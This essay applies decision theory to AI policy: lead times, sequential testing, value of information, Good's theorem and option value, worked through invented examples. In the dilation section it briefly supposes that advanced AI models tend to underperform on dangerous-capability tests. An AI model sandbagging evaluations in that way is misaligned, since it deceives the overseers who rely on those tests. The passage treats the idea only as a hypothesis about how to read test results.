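# Deciding about AI before the key uncertainties resolve

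## Decisions that fall due before the answers arrive

Governments, companies and funders have to make decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) without the facts that would settle them. Nobody knows how fast AI capabilities will grow over the next decade, or how dangerous the most capable systems will be. Regulators still write rules and laboratories still release models, and some of these decisions cannot wait for better knowledge because they take years to carry out. Statisticians worked on part of the problem of deciding under uncertainty during the Second World War, and technology policy researchers encountered it again with nuclear power.

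Suppose a health ministry is considering a plant that can produce new vaccines at short notice. The plant takes two years to build. The ministry wants it ready for one event, the day when AI systems can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. That day may come in three years. It may also never come, since obtaining and handling the biological material could stay too hard for amateurs. For the plant to be running in month 36, construction has to start by month 12. (The figures are only an illustration.)

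The *lead time* is the time between deciding on a measure and having it work, here 24 months. The *last useful start date* is the date of the event minus the lead time, here month 12. That date moves later only if the ministry learns that the event will come later or that the builders can work faster. A *pivotal question* is an open question whose answer would change which action is best, here whether AI will give amateurs the ability. The *resolution date* is the date by which someone has answered the pivotal question well enough to act on. If laboratory trials settle it in month 18, the resolution date falls after the last useful start date, which is called *asymmetric timing*. A ministry that waits for the trials before building will open its plant in month 42, six months late.

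How soon a question is resolved well enough to act on depends on how much certainty the decision-maker requires. A ministry prepared to build on a 30 per cent chance will reach that point sooner than one that insists on near-certainty. Decision-makers who require too much certainty therefore cause some of the gap between when they must decide and when they have an answer.

### Gathering evidence until one is sure enough

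The usual advice is to collect evidence first and decide when it is strong enough. The most exact version of that advice came from wartime weapons testing. The US Navy compared two projectile designs by firing them in pairs. Standard practice was to fix the number of firings beforehand, say 1,000, and to call a design superior if it won more than 53 per cent. A Navy captain objected that an experienced ordnance officer would often see the result long before the last firing. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis, then government statisticians at Columbia University, could not turn this objection into a method, so they took it to their colleague Abraham Wald, as Coleman recounts in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*.

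Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, replaced the fixed number of trials with a rule for deciding after each trial whether to accept the hypothesis, reject it, or make one more observation. The tester keeps a running ratio of how probable the results so far would be under one hypothesis to how probable they would be under the other. Testing continues while the ratio stays within a middle band, and the tester stops and acts once it leaves. In a companion article of the same year, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, Wald let the investigator choose the acceptable risk of each kind of mistake, which sets the width of the band. To keep each risk to at most 5 per cent, the tester can stop when the results are 20 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same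 error rates needs fewer observations on average.

The method does its job very well, but it assumes that the problem stays the same during testing. In Coleman's version, one of two states holds from the start and never changes, and the loss from a wrong decision is the same after the thousandth observation as after the first. The method also assumes that each observation has a known cost, so the tester can compare the cost of one more observation with what it is likely to reveal, and stop sooner if that cost doubles. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT, uses the same setup, with the cost of an observation on the same scale as the loss from a mistake. Both courses of action also remain available when testing stops, so the Navy could adopt either projectile whether it needed 200 firings or 2,000.

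The last of these assumptions fails under asymmetric timing. After month 12, the ministry can no longer build the plant in time, however good the evidence becomes. The assumption about cost also fails. Each month of study up to month 12 costs a month of salaries, but in the month that crosses the deadline, the whole value of having the plant ready is lost as well. If Wald's option of observing once more postpones the decision past the last useful start date, taking it means choosing against the measure, whether or not anyone records it as a choice.

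In an exercise in the MIT notes, doctors give a drug to one patient in each of a series of pairs and a placebo to the other, to find out whether the treated patient does better in 60 per cent of pairs or only 50 per cent. With a 5 per cent risk of error each way, the test takes an average of roughly 135 to 140 pairs by the notes' formulas. If one pair reports each week, that is more than two and a half years. A decision-maker who must start within a year for it to be useful would have 52 results by then. Those results would help with the decision, but in most runs the test would not yet have reached a conclusion.

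Evidence about AI fits Wald's model less well than evidence from drug trials does. In Wald's model, all observations come from the same source, so each adds to the ones before. A trial of last year's AI system tests something developers have since replaced, so some of its findings no longer apply.

### Waiting, committing, and observing

Decision-makers can respond in three broad ways. *Wait-and-see* means taking no costly step until someone has answered the pivotal question, though it allows plenty of research. *Commit-now* means choosing the full course of action today, with no planned revision. *Observe-and-update* means taking a first step now and stating in advance which observations would change the next steps.

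Suppose the vaccine plant's 24 months consist of nine months for design, permits and site purchase, followed by fifteen months of construction. The three strategies would then proceed as follows.

| Strategy | Before month 18 | If the trials find that amateurs can do it | If the trials find that they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait-and-see | Fund the trials, build nothing | Plant opens in month 42, six months late | No loss beyond the cost of the trials |
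| Commit-now | Build the whole plant from the start | Plant opens in month 24 | Ministry owns a plant that it did not need |
| Observe-and-update | Design the plant, buy the site, then hold | Plant opens in month 33, three months early | Ministry loses the cost of design and site |

Observe-and-update does well here because the first step shortens the remaining lead time. Nine months of early work cut it from 24 months to 15, which moved the last useful start date for construction from month 12 to month 21. The trial results arrive in month 18, so the first step turned a decision with asymmetric timing into one where the evidence arrives in time. A first step that left the remaining lead time unchanged, such as a working group or a statement of concern, would not have moved that date, and the ministry would in effect have been following wait-and-see.

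The strategy can also fail if the trials run late. Were they to finish in month 24, construction would end in month 39, too late for the event, and the ministry would still have paid for the design. Commit-now would then be the only one of the three strategies that delivers the plant in time, and whether it is worth the price depends on how likely and how severe the event is.

On the first day, observe-and-update and commit-now can look identical from outside, since both begin with architects and permits. The difference is that under observe-and-update, the ministry has written down, before the result is in, which finding would start construction and which would end the project. Without that record, people who have spent nine months on a design will tend to find reasons to continue.

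### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, gave the best-known statement of the difficulty in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

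Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with Collingridge's response to it. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices they can correct, rather than concluding that control is hopeless. He favored choices with a low *control cost*, which is the cost of applying a remedy if the choice proves mistaken. When nobody can tell that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake sinks less money. He also wanted mistakes to come to light quickly, and he counted long lead time among the marks of an inflexible technology, along with large unit size, heavy capital needs and dependence on special infrastructure. He traced these marks through nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

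Much of this counts against committing now. An early, large commitment can produce the evidence that seems to justify it. Collingridge called one example the hedging circle. Planners forecast high growth in energy demand and build supply for it just in case, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand rises to meet the forecast, so the planners never find out that they were wrong.

Asymmetric timing exposes a weakness in Collingridge's remedy, though. He held that society should avoid decisions that it cannot take in small steps. That is sound advice for someone choosing which technology to build. It is less helpful for someone choosing a defence against a technology that others are building, because a defence can be useless until it is finished. A half-built vaccine plant, for example, makes no vaccine. The ministry could divide its project into stages only because a design has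 value before construction starts, and not every measure can be divided in this way.

The standard statement of this problem for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, is the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report is a scientific review by more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, and it recommends no particular policy. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues think the dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is weakest. The evidence they review is now robust for harms from AI-generated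 media and for weaknesses in cybersecurity, but for risks that depend on future capabilities it consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

In 2025, several AI companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That question is still partly open, because it remains hard to tell how much material obstacles hold novices back. The companies released the models without waiting for an answer, but added safeguards. Companies can add such safeguards quickly and relax them later, so this case is a poor guide to measures that take years to put in place.

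Collingridge compared early with late, and Bengio and colleagues compare acting too early with waiting too long, but neither statement includes a date. Whether a given month is too early or too late depends on the lead time of the measure under discussion. The health ministry faces the same general dilemma in months 6 and 13, but in month 6 it can still wait for evidence, while in month 13 it is too late to have the plant ready by month 36.

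### Whether the answer comes at all

Both statements also assume that the evidence will eventually arrive, which Nordström (2021) doubts in *AI under great uncertainty*. Writing about AI in public services, she argues that decisions on AI policy fall under "great uncertainty", which neither time nor new information can be expected to remove. Her argument relies on a classification by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. More facts can reduce uncertainty about the state of the world, but they do not necessarily reduce uncertainty about what is possible or where the limits of the decision lie, and they seldom settle which values should count. When officials disagree over what "AI" covers, or over how to weigh privacy against efficiency, no trial will end the disagreement, so they have no resolution date to wait for.

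This is too strong a verdict on every AI question, because Hansson's own classification allows for questions that facts can answer, such as whether a given model helps novices in a laboratory. But the classification does provide a useful check. Before anyone waits for an answer, they should be able to describe the observation that would count as one.

The philosopher Toby Ord reaches a similar conclusion about the factual question of when AI will transform the world. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he defines transformative AI as AI capable enough to bring changes on the scale of a civilisation, such as doubling the rate of technological progress. He thinks officials who hear that experts disagree about the date tend to make one of two mistakes. Some pick whichever date suits them and act as if it were certain, while others put off acting until the experts agree. Ord replies that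 the uncertainty is "very unlikely to be resolved until the events are upon us". By then, he argues, only crude, hurried responses will be left, so waiting for certainty in effect means choosing one of them.

He supports this with the record of the forecasts. On Metaculus, a prediction site, the average forecast of the time left until human-level AI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year window. Surveys of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 found that expected dates moved about 30 per cent nearer in one year, while individual answers still varied widely. A great deal of new evidence shifted the middle of the forecasts a long way, but people who had all seen it still disagreed. Individual forecasters are unsure too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent advocate of early dates, puts his median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks at 2030, yet his 80 per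 cent interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.

With a spread like that, the last useful start date is no longer a single day. Kokotajlo gives a 27 per cent chance that such AI exists by 2028. A two-year measure that someone begins in 2026 therefore has a chance of roughly 27 per cent of coming too late. Put off the start until 2028, and the measure is ready in 2030, when the chance is about 50 per cent. Delay costs something every year, and in no year does starting become pointless. Ord makes the same point about writing a book, which in his experience needs about five years to have an effect. He sees a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time, so the book keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have had. (He also recommends giving early arrival somewhat more weight in planning than its probability alone would suggest.)

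The argument against waiting has a gap. The health ministry only needs to know whether AI will reach some threshold within its lead time, and that might become clear even while the exact year remains uncertain. Ord relies on a record of disagreement about dates, which bears less on whether warning signs would appear two years or six months ahead. Observe-and-update depends on such signs. Without them, the only options would be commit-now or accepting the risk.

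### Questions that may resolve in time

This does not apply to every AI decision. Waiting may well work, at least in part, for decisions about AI's effect on jobs. Economists disagree about how large the effect will be, but it has begun to show up in data while it is still small. Bengio and colleagues report no effect so far on overall employment and some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in a few exposed occupations, such as writing. If the change stays gradual, a finance ministry can follow it in the employment statistics and extend unemployment benefits within months of seeing a clear rise in unemployment. In that case, the ministry can start after the evidence comes in and still act in time, so wait-and-see is a reasonable strategy.

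The same ministry may also be considering what universities teach. A new degree course takes a year or two to set up and three or four more to produce graduates, so the last useful date to start one could fall years before the statistics are clear. Both decisions depend on the same pivotal question, but only the decision on benefits can wait for the answer. Even that also assumes the labour market changes gradually. Ord's examples of a transformed world include one in which AI has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and if the labour market moved towards that within a year or two, the decision on benefits might come late too.

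## What evidence is worth when there is a deadline

The *value of information* measures how much an observation improves a decision. It is the expected result of the best choice after the observation, minus the expected result of the best choice without it. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer of Harvard worked out the calculation in a 1961 textbook, and Ronald Howard of Stanford developed a general theory of it in 1966.

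*The Value of Information in War*, a plain-language account of Howard's theory, illustrates it with an umbrella. There is a 10 per cent chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit, so going without an umbrella has an expected cost of $50. If an umbrella costs $20 and keeps the suit dry, buying one is the better choice. Someone with a perfect forecast would buy one only when rain was coming, one time in ten, at an average cost of $2. The forecast is therefore worth $18 if it arrives before the shop closes and nothing if it arrives later, however accurate it is.

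In symbols, with *a* for an action, *x* for a possible result of the observation, and *U* for how good the outcome is:

Value of information = Σₓ P(x) · maxₐ E[U | a, x] − maxₐ E[U | a]

The first part equals the expected outcome of choosing the best action after seeing the result, minus the expected outcome of the best action chosen without seeing it. The expected outcome of choosing after seeing the result is the sum, over all possible results, of each result's probability times the best expected outcome any action offers given that result. When the outcomes are costs, the best action has the lowest expected cost, and the value of information is the reduction in expected cost.

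### Preparing for fast AI

Suppose a government can prepare for a sudden disruption from AI. Preparing takes two years and costs 10 (the numbers are invented, and the unit could be billions of dollars). With probability 0.2, AI advances fast and the disruption comes at the end of year three. The disruption costs 100 if the government is unprepared and 30 if it is prepared. If AI advances slowly, there is no disruption. To be ready in time, the government must start preparing by the end of year one.

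With no further evidence, preparing has an expected cost of 16, made up of a certain 10 plus a 0.2 chance of losing 30. Never preparing has an expected cost of 20. The government should therefore prepare, even though there is an 80 per cent chance that preparation will prove unnecessary.

Now suppose the government will learn from research, before the end of year one, whether AI will be fast or slow. It then prepares only if AI will be fast, in which case it pays 10 for preparation and 30 for the disruption. Its expected cost is 0.2 × 40 = 8. Without the research, its lowest possible expected cost was 16, so the research is worth 8.

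If the same perfect answer arrives in year two, a government that has waited for it can no longer use it, because preparation would finish in year four, after the disruption. The government's expected cost is then 20, the same as if it had never planned to prepare, and 4 more than if it had prepared at the start without the answer. That loss of 4 comes from waiting. The late answer itself is worth zero, because the government could have prepared at the start and ignored the research.

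Preparing for fast AI can be worthwhile even if fast AI is unlikely, because preparation costs 10 either way and saves 70 if AI is fast. If the probability of fast AI is *q*, the expected cost is 10 + 30*q* with preparation and 100*q* without it. The two are equal when *q* is 1/7, or about 14 per cent. This probability is the *action threshold*, and it depends only on the costs. A government that waited until fast AI was more likely than not would still be unprepared at 40 per cent, where its expected cost would be 40 instead of 22.

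Forecasters disagree widely about when transformative AI will arrive, but for a particular decision the size of the disagreement matters less than whether the threshold lies within it. If one adviser puts the chance of fast AI at 20 per cent and another at 60, both should recommend preparing, and finding out whose forecast was better would not change their advice. Advisers at 5 and 20 per cent are closer together but would recommend opposite things, because the threshold lies between their estimates.

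Perfect information is worth most to someone close to the threshold. In this example, its value peaks at about 8.6, when the probability of fast AI is 1/7. It is worth only 1.2 at a probability of 2 per cent and 1 at 90 per cent, because the government would rarely change its decision after learning the answer.

### Evidence that can be wrong

Real evidence about AI is seldom perfect. Suppose there are 100 possible futures, and AI will be fast in 20 of them and slow in 80. A test in year one raises an alarm in 80 per cent of the fast futures and a false alarm in 10 per cent of the slow ones.

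The test raises an alarm in 16 of the fast futures and 8 of the slow ones. After an alarm, the probability of fast AI is 16 out of 24, or two in three, so the government should prepare. Only 4 of the other 76 futures are fast. That is about 5 per cent, which is below the threshold, so without an alarm the government should hold off. Its loss is 40 in 16 futures, 10 in 8 futures, 100 in the 4 that the test missed, and nothing in the remaining 72. The test therefore cuts the average loss from 16 to 11.2. That makes it worth 4.8, somewhat more than half as much as the perfect answer.

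A weaker test might detect fast AI 60 per cent of the time and give a false alarm 50 per cent of the time. Out of 100 futures, it would raise an alarm in 12 of the 20 fast ones and 40 of the 80 slow ones, so an alarm increases the probability of fast AI from 20 to 23 per cent. Without an alarm, 8 of the remaining 48 futures are fast, and the probability falls to 17 per cent. Both probabilities are above the 14 per cent threshold for preparing, so the government should prepare whatever the result. Because the test doesn't change the decision, the expected cost is still 16 and the test is worth nothing.

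| What the government does | Expected cost | Value of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares at once without evidence | 16 | – |
| Never prepares | 20 | – |
| Gets a perfect answer in year one, then chooses | 8 | 8 |
| Gets the 80/10 test in year one, then chooses | 11.2 | 4.8 |
| Gets the 60/50 test in year one, then chooses | 16 | 0 |
| Waits for a perfect answer in year two | 20 | 0 (waiting itself loses 4) |

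The weak test carries information, since its results move the probability in the right direction. But an observation is worth something to a decision-maker only if at least one of its possible results would change what they do. Many scientifically interesting studies could fail this condition for the decision at hand.

A test affects a government that would otherwise prepare in two ways. The government saves 10 each time the test correctly leads it to skip preparation. It loses 60 each time the test misses fast AI, because the disruption costs 100 without preparation and 40 with it, including the cost of preparing. With the better test, it saves 10 in 72 of 100 futures and loses 60 in 4, for the same average gain of 4.8. With the weak test, it would save 10 in 40 futures and lose 60 in 8. Holding off after every quiet result would cost 16.8 on average, which is worse than having no test.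 Here, a test with a 60 per cent detection rate is useful only if its false-alarm rate is below 40 per cent.

Weak tests can add up, though. Suppose the government can run the 60/50 test twice, and that the errors in the two runs are independent. Two quiet results bring the probability of fast AI down to 13.8 per cent, just under the threshold, so it would make sense to hold off. The pair of tests is worth only about 0.08, but the value grows as the government adds more runs. Wald's method of sampling until the evidence is strong enough relies on this kind of accumulation. Under a deadline, the government can use only the runs that finish by the end of year one, and runs that share a flaw add little to one another.

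### Good's theorem

So far the evidence has either helped or made no difference. The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds in general if the evidence is free. Someone who chooses by expected utility can never expect to lose by looking at it before acting, so the value of information, in the notation above, is never negative. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) recounts that Frank Ramsey had already reached this result in an unpublished note, and that Hosiasson anticipated the argument in a 1931 article. Leonard Savage also proved a version in 1954.

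The theorem looks like a general argument for gathering evidence first, so its premises matter. Most of them are explicit in the reconstruction by Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*:

- The decision-maker has a single probability for each relevant event and picks the action with the highest expected utility.
- They update by *conditionalization*. After an alarm, their new probability of fast AI is the old probability of "fast AI and an alarm" divided by the old probability of an alarm. This is the calculation that gave 16 out of 24.
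- They expect to update in this way.
- The possible results do not overlap and leave no gaps, and the decision-maker finds out which one occurred.
- Looking is free, which excludes costs in money, time and lost opportunities.
- Looking does not affect the events on which success depends. (This can fail in a contest, where a rival may react to the fact that someone has looked.)
- The same actions are available after looking as before.

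The next table splits the expected costs of the readiness example by the result of the 80/10 test. Each figure is already multiplied by the probability of the futures it covers, so the columns add up to the total.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prepare | 7.2 | 8.8 | 16 |
| Never prepare | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Choose the cheaper action in each column | 7.2 | 4 | 11.2 |

The test lets a government pick the lowest figure in each column instead of one row for both columns, and the lowest figures can never add up to more than the total of any single row. Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy, where a country that sets the best tax regime for each state separately will do at least as well overall as one that applies a single regime everywhere. For the 60/50 test, the lowest figures are both in the "always prepare" row, so using the test leaves the total unchanged.

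The theorem extends to evidence that leaves people uncertain, which includes most evidence about AI. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) proves the same result for people who update on uncertain information by a rule due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. An official who reads a blurred result and ends up 70 per cent sure that it was an alarm can therefore expect not to lose by reading it.

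The guarantee holds only on average, as calculated with the decision-maker's own probabilities. In 4 futures out of 100, the better test still leaves the government unprepared when it would have been ready without the test. This does not contradict Good, because the government saves more across the other 96 futures than it loses in those 4.

### When looking takes time

Good's argument depends mostly on the premise that looking at evidence is free, and waiting for evidence usually isn't. Ahmed and Salow say explicitly that Good never told anyone to accept "the opportunity cost of constant dithering".

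Good's theorem, like Wald's test, assumes that the same actions stay available, and a missed deadline breaks that assumption. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a choice between performing one of several acts now and learning something before performing one of the same acts. He considers the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" if taken without restrictions. The theorem therefore doesn't support waiting when a government's best option would lapse in the meantime.

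It does support a more limited kind of waiting. Suppose research has a probability *r* of delivering the perfect answer by the end of year one. A government that waits indefinitely for the answer has an expected cost of 8*r* + 20(1 − *r*), which is better than preparing at once only if *r* is above one in three. A government that waits only until the last useful start date, and then prepares if it still has no answer, has an expected cost of 8*r* + 16(1 − *r*), which is never more than the 16 expected from preparing at once. The two governments may look the same for a whole year.

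Waiting is riskier when the deadline is uncertain. Suppose there is a chance *s* that fast AI, if it comes, brings the disruption during year three instead of at its end. A government that prepared at the outset would still be ready, but one that started at the end of year one would be too late and would pay for both the preparation and the full disruption. Waiting a year for a perfect answer then costs 8 + 14*s* on average, which is still better than preparing at once as long as *s* is below 57 per cent. With the 80/10 test, waiting costs 11.2 + 11.2*s*, and the limit falls to 43 per cent.

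These limits are higher than one might expect. An uncertain deadline does not by itself make it right to act at once, and a year's wait can be worth a considerable risk of being late if it will bring good evidence. The case for waiting gets much weaker if the evidence is poor or may itself be delayed. With the 60/50 test, there is nothing to set against even a small risk. (The calculation changes again if the government can split its preparation into a cheap first stage and an expensive second one.)

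### Probabilities that are only a range

Good also assumed that decision-makers can put a single number on each uncertain event. Officials may be unable to do that for AI and willing to give only a range. In *When Ignorance Is Bliss* (2004), Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern argue that people with this kind of uncertainty are sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information. One reason is *dilation*, in which new information widens the range.

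A small change to the readiness example produces this seemingly paradoxical result. Suppose officials agree that there is a 20 per cent chance of fast AI. They test a current AI model on a dangerous task but disagree about what a failure would mean. Some think a failure would indicate a lack of ability, and that in a fast future the model would fail only 20 per cent of the time. Others think more advanced models tend to underperform in tests, and that in a fast future the model would fail 80 per cent of the time. Everyone agrees that in a slow future it would fail half the time.

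Before the test, everyone puts the chance of fast AI at 20 per cent. If the model fails, officials who take failure to mean inability lower their estimate to 9 per cent, while those who suspect underperformance raise theirs to 29 per cent. If the model succeeds, the first group moves to 29 per cent and the second to 9 per cent. Either way, the government then knows only that the figure is somewhere from 9 to 29 per cent, a range that includes the 14 per cent threshold for action.

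Suppose the government spends money only when every reading of the evidence supports doing so. Before the test, it would have prepared, at an expected cost of 16. After the test, it holds off whatever the result, and its expected cost rises to 20. It could have worked this out in advance and cancelled the test.

However, the damage depends heavily on the decision rule. A government that guards against the more worrying reading will prepare after either result. So will one that considers the two readings equally likely, because averaging them brings the probability back to exactly 20 per cent. The test neither helps nor harms these governments. The danger is greatest in a committee where either camp can veto spending, because disagreement about what the evidence means can then lead the committee not to act.

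### Misreading the evidence

Even with precise probabilities and no delay, free evidence helps only people who respond to it well. Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good's argument assumes a person is certain they will update by conditionalization. Someone who lacks that certainty can be rationally required to refuse free, relevant information, and Neth thinks there are good reasons to lack it.

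The 60/50 test shows how this could happen to a government. A quiet result should lower the government's probability of fast AI only to 17 per cent, so it should still prepare. But a minister under pressure to save money may treat the result as a reason not to. If officials know this will happen, they should expect a cost of 16.8 with the test and 16 without it, which gives them a reason not to commission it. They could also commission the test and remove the danger by fixing the response beforehand, but in this case that would make it obvious that the test has no bearing on the decision.

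Ahmed and Salow challenge the premise that people always find out which result they received. They imagine a clock face with one hand, 60 positions and no markings. An observer who glances at it can tell where the hand points only to within one position. If it points at 53, she can't rule out 52, 53 or 54, and two of those are even. She can buy a bet for 60 cents that pays $1 if the number is even, or a similar bet on odd. Before looking, she would reject both, since each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. After looking, she thinks "even" has a 67 per cent chance, buys that bet and loses. She buys the losing bet wherever the hand points, so she would do better not to look.

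Philosophers dispute whether this is the right account of what a glance teaches. Ahmed and Salow grant that the account is far from obvious, and argue that Good's theorem can hardly be a platitude if it depends on it. The example gives little reason to doubt the value of evidence in policy, because a laboratory that writes down "alarm" or "no alarm" knows which result it received. Ahmed and Salow's alternative to Good's advice is more useful. They recommend making one's act depend on the answer to a question, and looking first only when looking is a way to do that. A government follows this advice when it decides to prepare if the test raises an alarm and hold off if it does not. It cannot follow the advice by commissioning a study for year two, because by then its readiness can no longer depend on what the study finds.

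### Learning that leads away from the truth

More evidence can also make people's beliefs less accurate for a time, even if they interpret it correctly according to their model of the world. Climate researchers call this *negative learning*. It happens when the model leaves out something important, so each new result makes people more confident in the wrong answer.

Research on the ozone layer went through such a period. By the early 1980s, scientists had better measurements of the reactions by which chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, destroy ozone. Models using these measurements predicted less damage than before. In 1984 the US National Research Council estimated that total ozone would eventually fall by only 2 to 4 per cent if emissions stayed at their 1980 level. But the models generally omitted reactions on the surfaces of particles in the atmosphere,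 which scientists had assumed were too slow to matter. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Ozone loss over the middle latitudes later proved greater than the models had predicted, too.

The low estimates of ozone loss supported the many governments that preferred to wait and learn. Governments also delayed because industry opposed regulation and public concern had faded after early limits on aerosol sprays. Historians disagree about how much the discovery of the ozone hole contributed to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that began to limit CFCs. Still, a government that relied on the best models of 1984, which drew on a decade of careful research, would have underestimated the danger.

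Good's theorem does not help here, because it guarantees an expected gain only according to the decision-maker's own model. Suppose the government believes that its test detects fast AI 80 per cent of the time, but the real rate is 20 per cent because the disruption will come by a route the test does not cover. The government expects a cost of 11.2 from following the test. The true expected cost is 18.4, which is worse than preparing without the test. The test remains worth following until its real detection rate drops below 40 per cent, half of what the government believed, so modest overconfidence would do little harm to this decision.

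Repeating the test makes matters worse. After one quiet result, the government puts the chance of fast AI at 5 per cent, and after two, at about 1 per cent. Someone who knew the true detection rate would still put the chance above 16 per cent after two quiet results, and would still prepare. Over many years, the government might notice that its predictions kept failing, but it has only until the end of year one. Before then, a different test that covers the route this one misses would help more than any number of repeats.

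## Irreversible steps and the value of keeping options open

Good's theorem assumes that the same actions stay available while the evidence comes in. Decision-makers often influence whether that is true. Suppose a laboratory is deciding whether to publish the weights of an AI model, the numbers that anyone with enough computing power can use to run it. Once the weights are public, copies spread and the laboratory cannot recall them. If it waits a year, it can still publish them. Waiting therefore has *option value*, the extra worth an action has because it leaves later choices open. Economists first calculated option value in the 1970s, for decisions about roads and wilderness.

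### What an irreversible choice gives up

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed the development of natural land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Both papers concluded that analysts who replace uncertain future benefits with their average will approve irreversible projects too often, even if they don't mind risk. Fisher later admitted that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had done this.

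He made the admission in Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, which reduces the argument to two periods. His example is a tract of land, but the laboratory's choice has the same structure. Say that publishing the weights brings a benefit of 2 in the first period, from outside research. In the second period, public weights bring 6 if misuse turns out to be rare, which has a probability of 0.7, and do 10 of damage if misuse is common. Holding the weights back brings nothing in either period. (The numbers are invented.)

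Publishing now is worth 2 + 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 10 = 3.2. If the laboratory waits and learns nothing, it will publish in the second period anyway, because the expected value is still positive at 1.2. If it learns before the second period whether misuse is rare, it will publish only if it is, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. The laboratory should therefore publish now unless it expects to learn this by waiting.

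In symbols, with *B₁* and *B₂* for the benefits in each period and *θ* for the uncertain fact:

Publish now: B₁(publish) + E[B₂(publish, θ)]

Hold and learn: B₁(hold) + E[max{B₂(hold, θ), B₂(publish, θ)}]

Hold without learning: B₁(hold) + max{E[B₂(hold, θ)], E[B₂(publish, θ)]}

Option value is the difference that learning makes to the worth of holding:

Option value = E[max{B₂(hold, θ), B₂(publish, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(hold, θ)], E[B₂(publish, θ)]}

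Here it is 4.2 − 1.2 = 3. It can never be negative, for the same reason that free evidence cannot have a negative value in Good's theorem. Publishing now is worth the same with or without learning, because no choice remains afterwards. The prospect of learning can therefore favour only the reversible action. Economists call this the *irreversibility effect*.

The option value of 3 overstates the laboratory's overall gain from learning. Without the prospect of learning, it would have published, with an expected payoff of 3.2, so learning improves its best plan by only 1. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) draws this distinction between option value and the value of information in the decision as a whole.

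The derivation also depends on where the evidence comes from. An earlier note, *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985), points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. A laboratory that keeps its weights private may learn very little about how strangers would misuse them, and holding back would then be worth closer to 1.2 than to 4.2.

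### The option to postpone spending

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the same idea for business investment in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. In the version Fisher sets out, a firm can spend 1,000 on a factory that makes one item a year forever, and it cannot recover the cost if it later changes its mind. The item sells for 100 now, and from next year it will sell for either 150 or 50, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10 per cent. If the firm builds now, its expected revenue is 1,100 in today's money, so the project would pass a standard appraisal with an expected profit of 100.

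An owner who waits a year will build only if the price goes up. There is a 50 per cent chance of that, and the profit would be 650, so waiting is worth about 295 today after discounting for the year's delay. That is 195 more than building now, even though waiting gives up the first year's sale. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states the general rule that an irreversible investment is worth making only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. By the same rule, the laboratory does better to wait, because a year's delay loses it 2 and brings an option value of 3.

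Fisher proves that Dixit and Pindyck's option value and his own have the same mathematical form. Postponing a decision and learning more are valuable only in combination. This equivalence is awkward for AI policy. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning supports caution about causing irreversible damage, while Dixit and Pindyck's supports caution about spending money that can't be recovered, and the two can conflict because preventing damage usually costs money.

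### When the prospect of learning favours a larger first step

The irreversibility effect always holds for all-or-nothing choices like the laboratory's. In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) studied choices in which the decision-maker can also decide how large a step to take. In his model, someone takes a first step, sees a signal, takes a second step and then learns the truth. He kept the initial uncertainty fixed and varied only how much the signal would reveal.

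Expecting to learn more later sometimes leads people to commit less now. A planner who can pave any share of some farmland will pave less at first if he expects to know more before the next round of building. A manufacturer who can order equipment cheaply now or at a higher price later will also order less now if he expects to know more by then.

The effect can fail for someone deciding how much to save. Money spent on consumption today is gone, so early consumption is the irreversible step. Better information about future returns gives the saver a reason to keep more money available, but it also lets her use her savings more efficiently, so she can afford to consume more today. In Epstein's model, the outcome depends on her coefficient of relative risk aversion, which also measures how much she dislikes uneven consumption over time. The prospect of learning makes her save more if the coefficient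 is below 1 and less if it is above 1.

Suppose the coefficient is 2, the three periods are equally important, savings earn no interest in the first period, and savings in the second are equally likely to quadruple or shrink to a quarter. Under Epstein's formulas, she saves 71 per cent of her wealth if she will learn nothing in advance and 70 per cent if she will know the return before she next decides. The difference is small for such extreme returns, but it refutes the claim that expecting to learn always favours caution.

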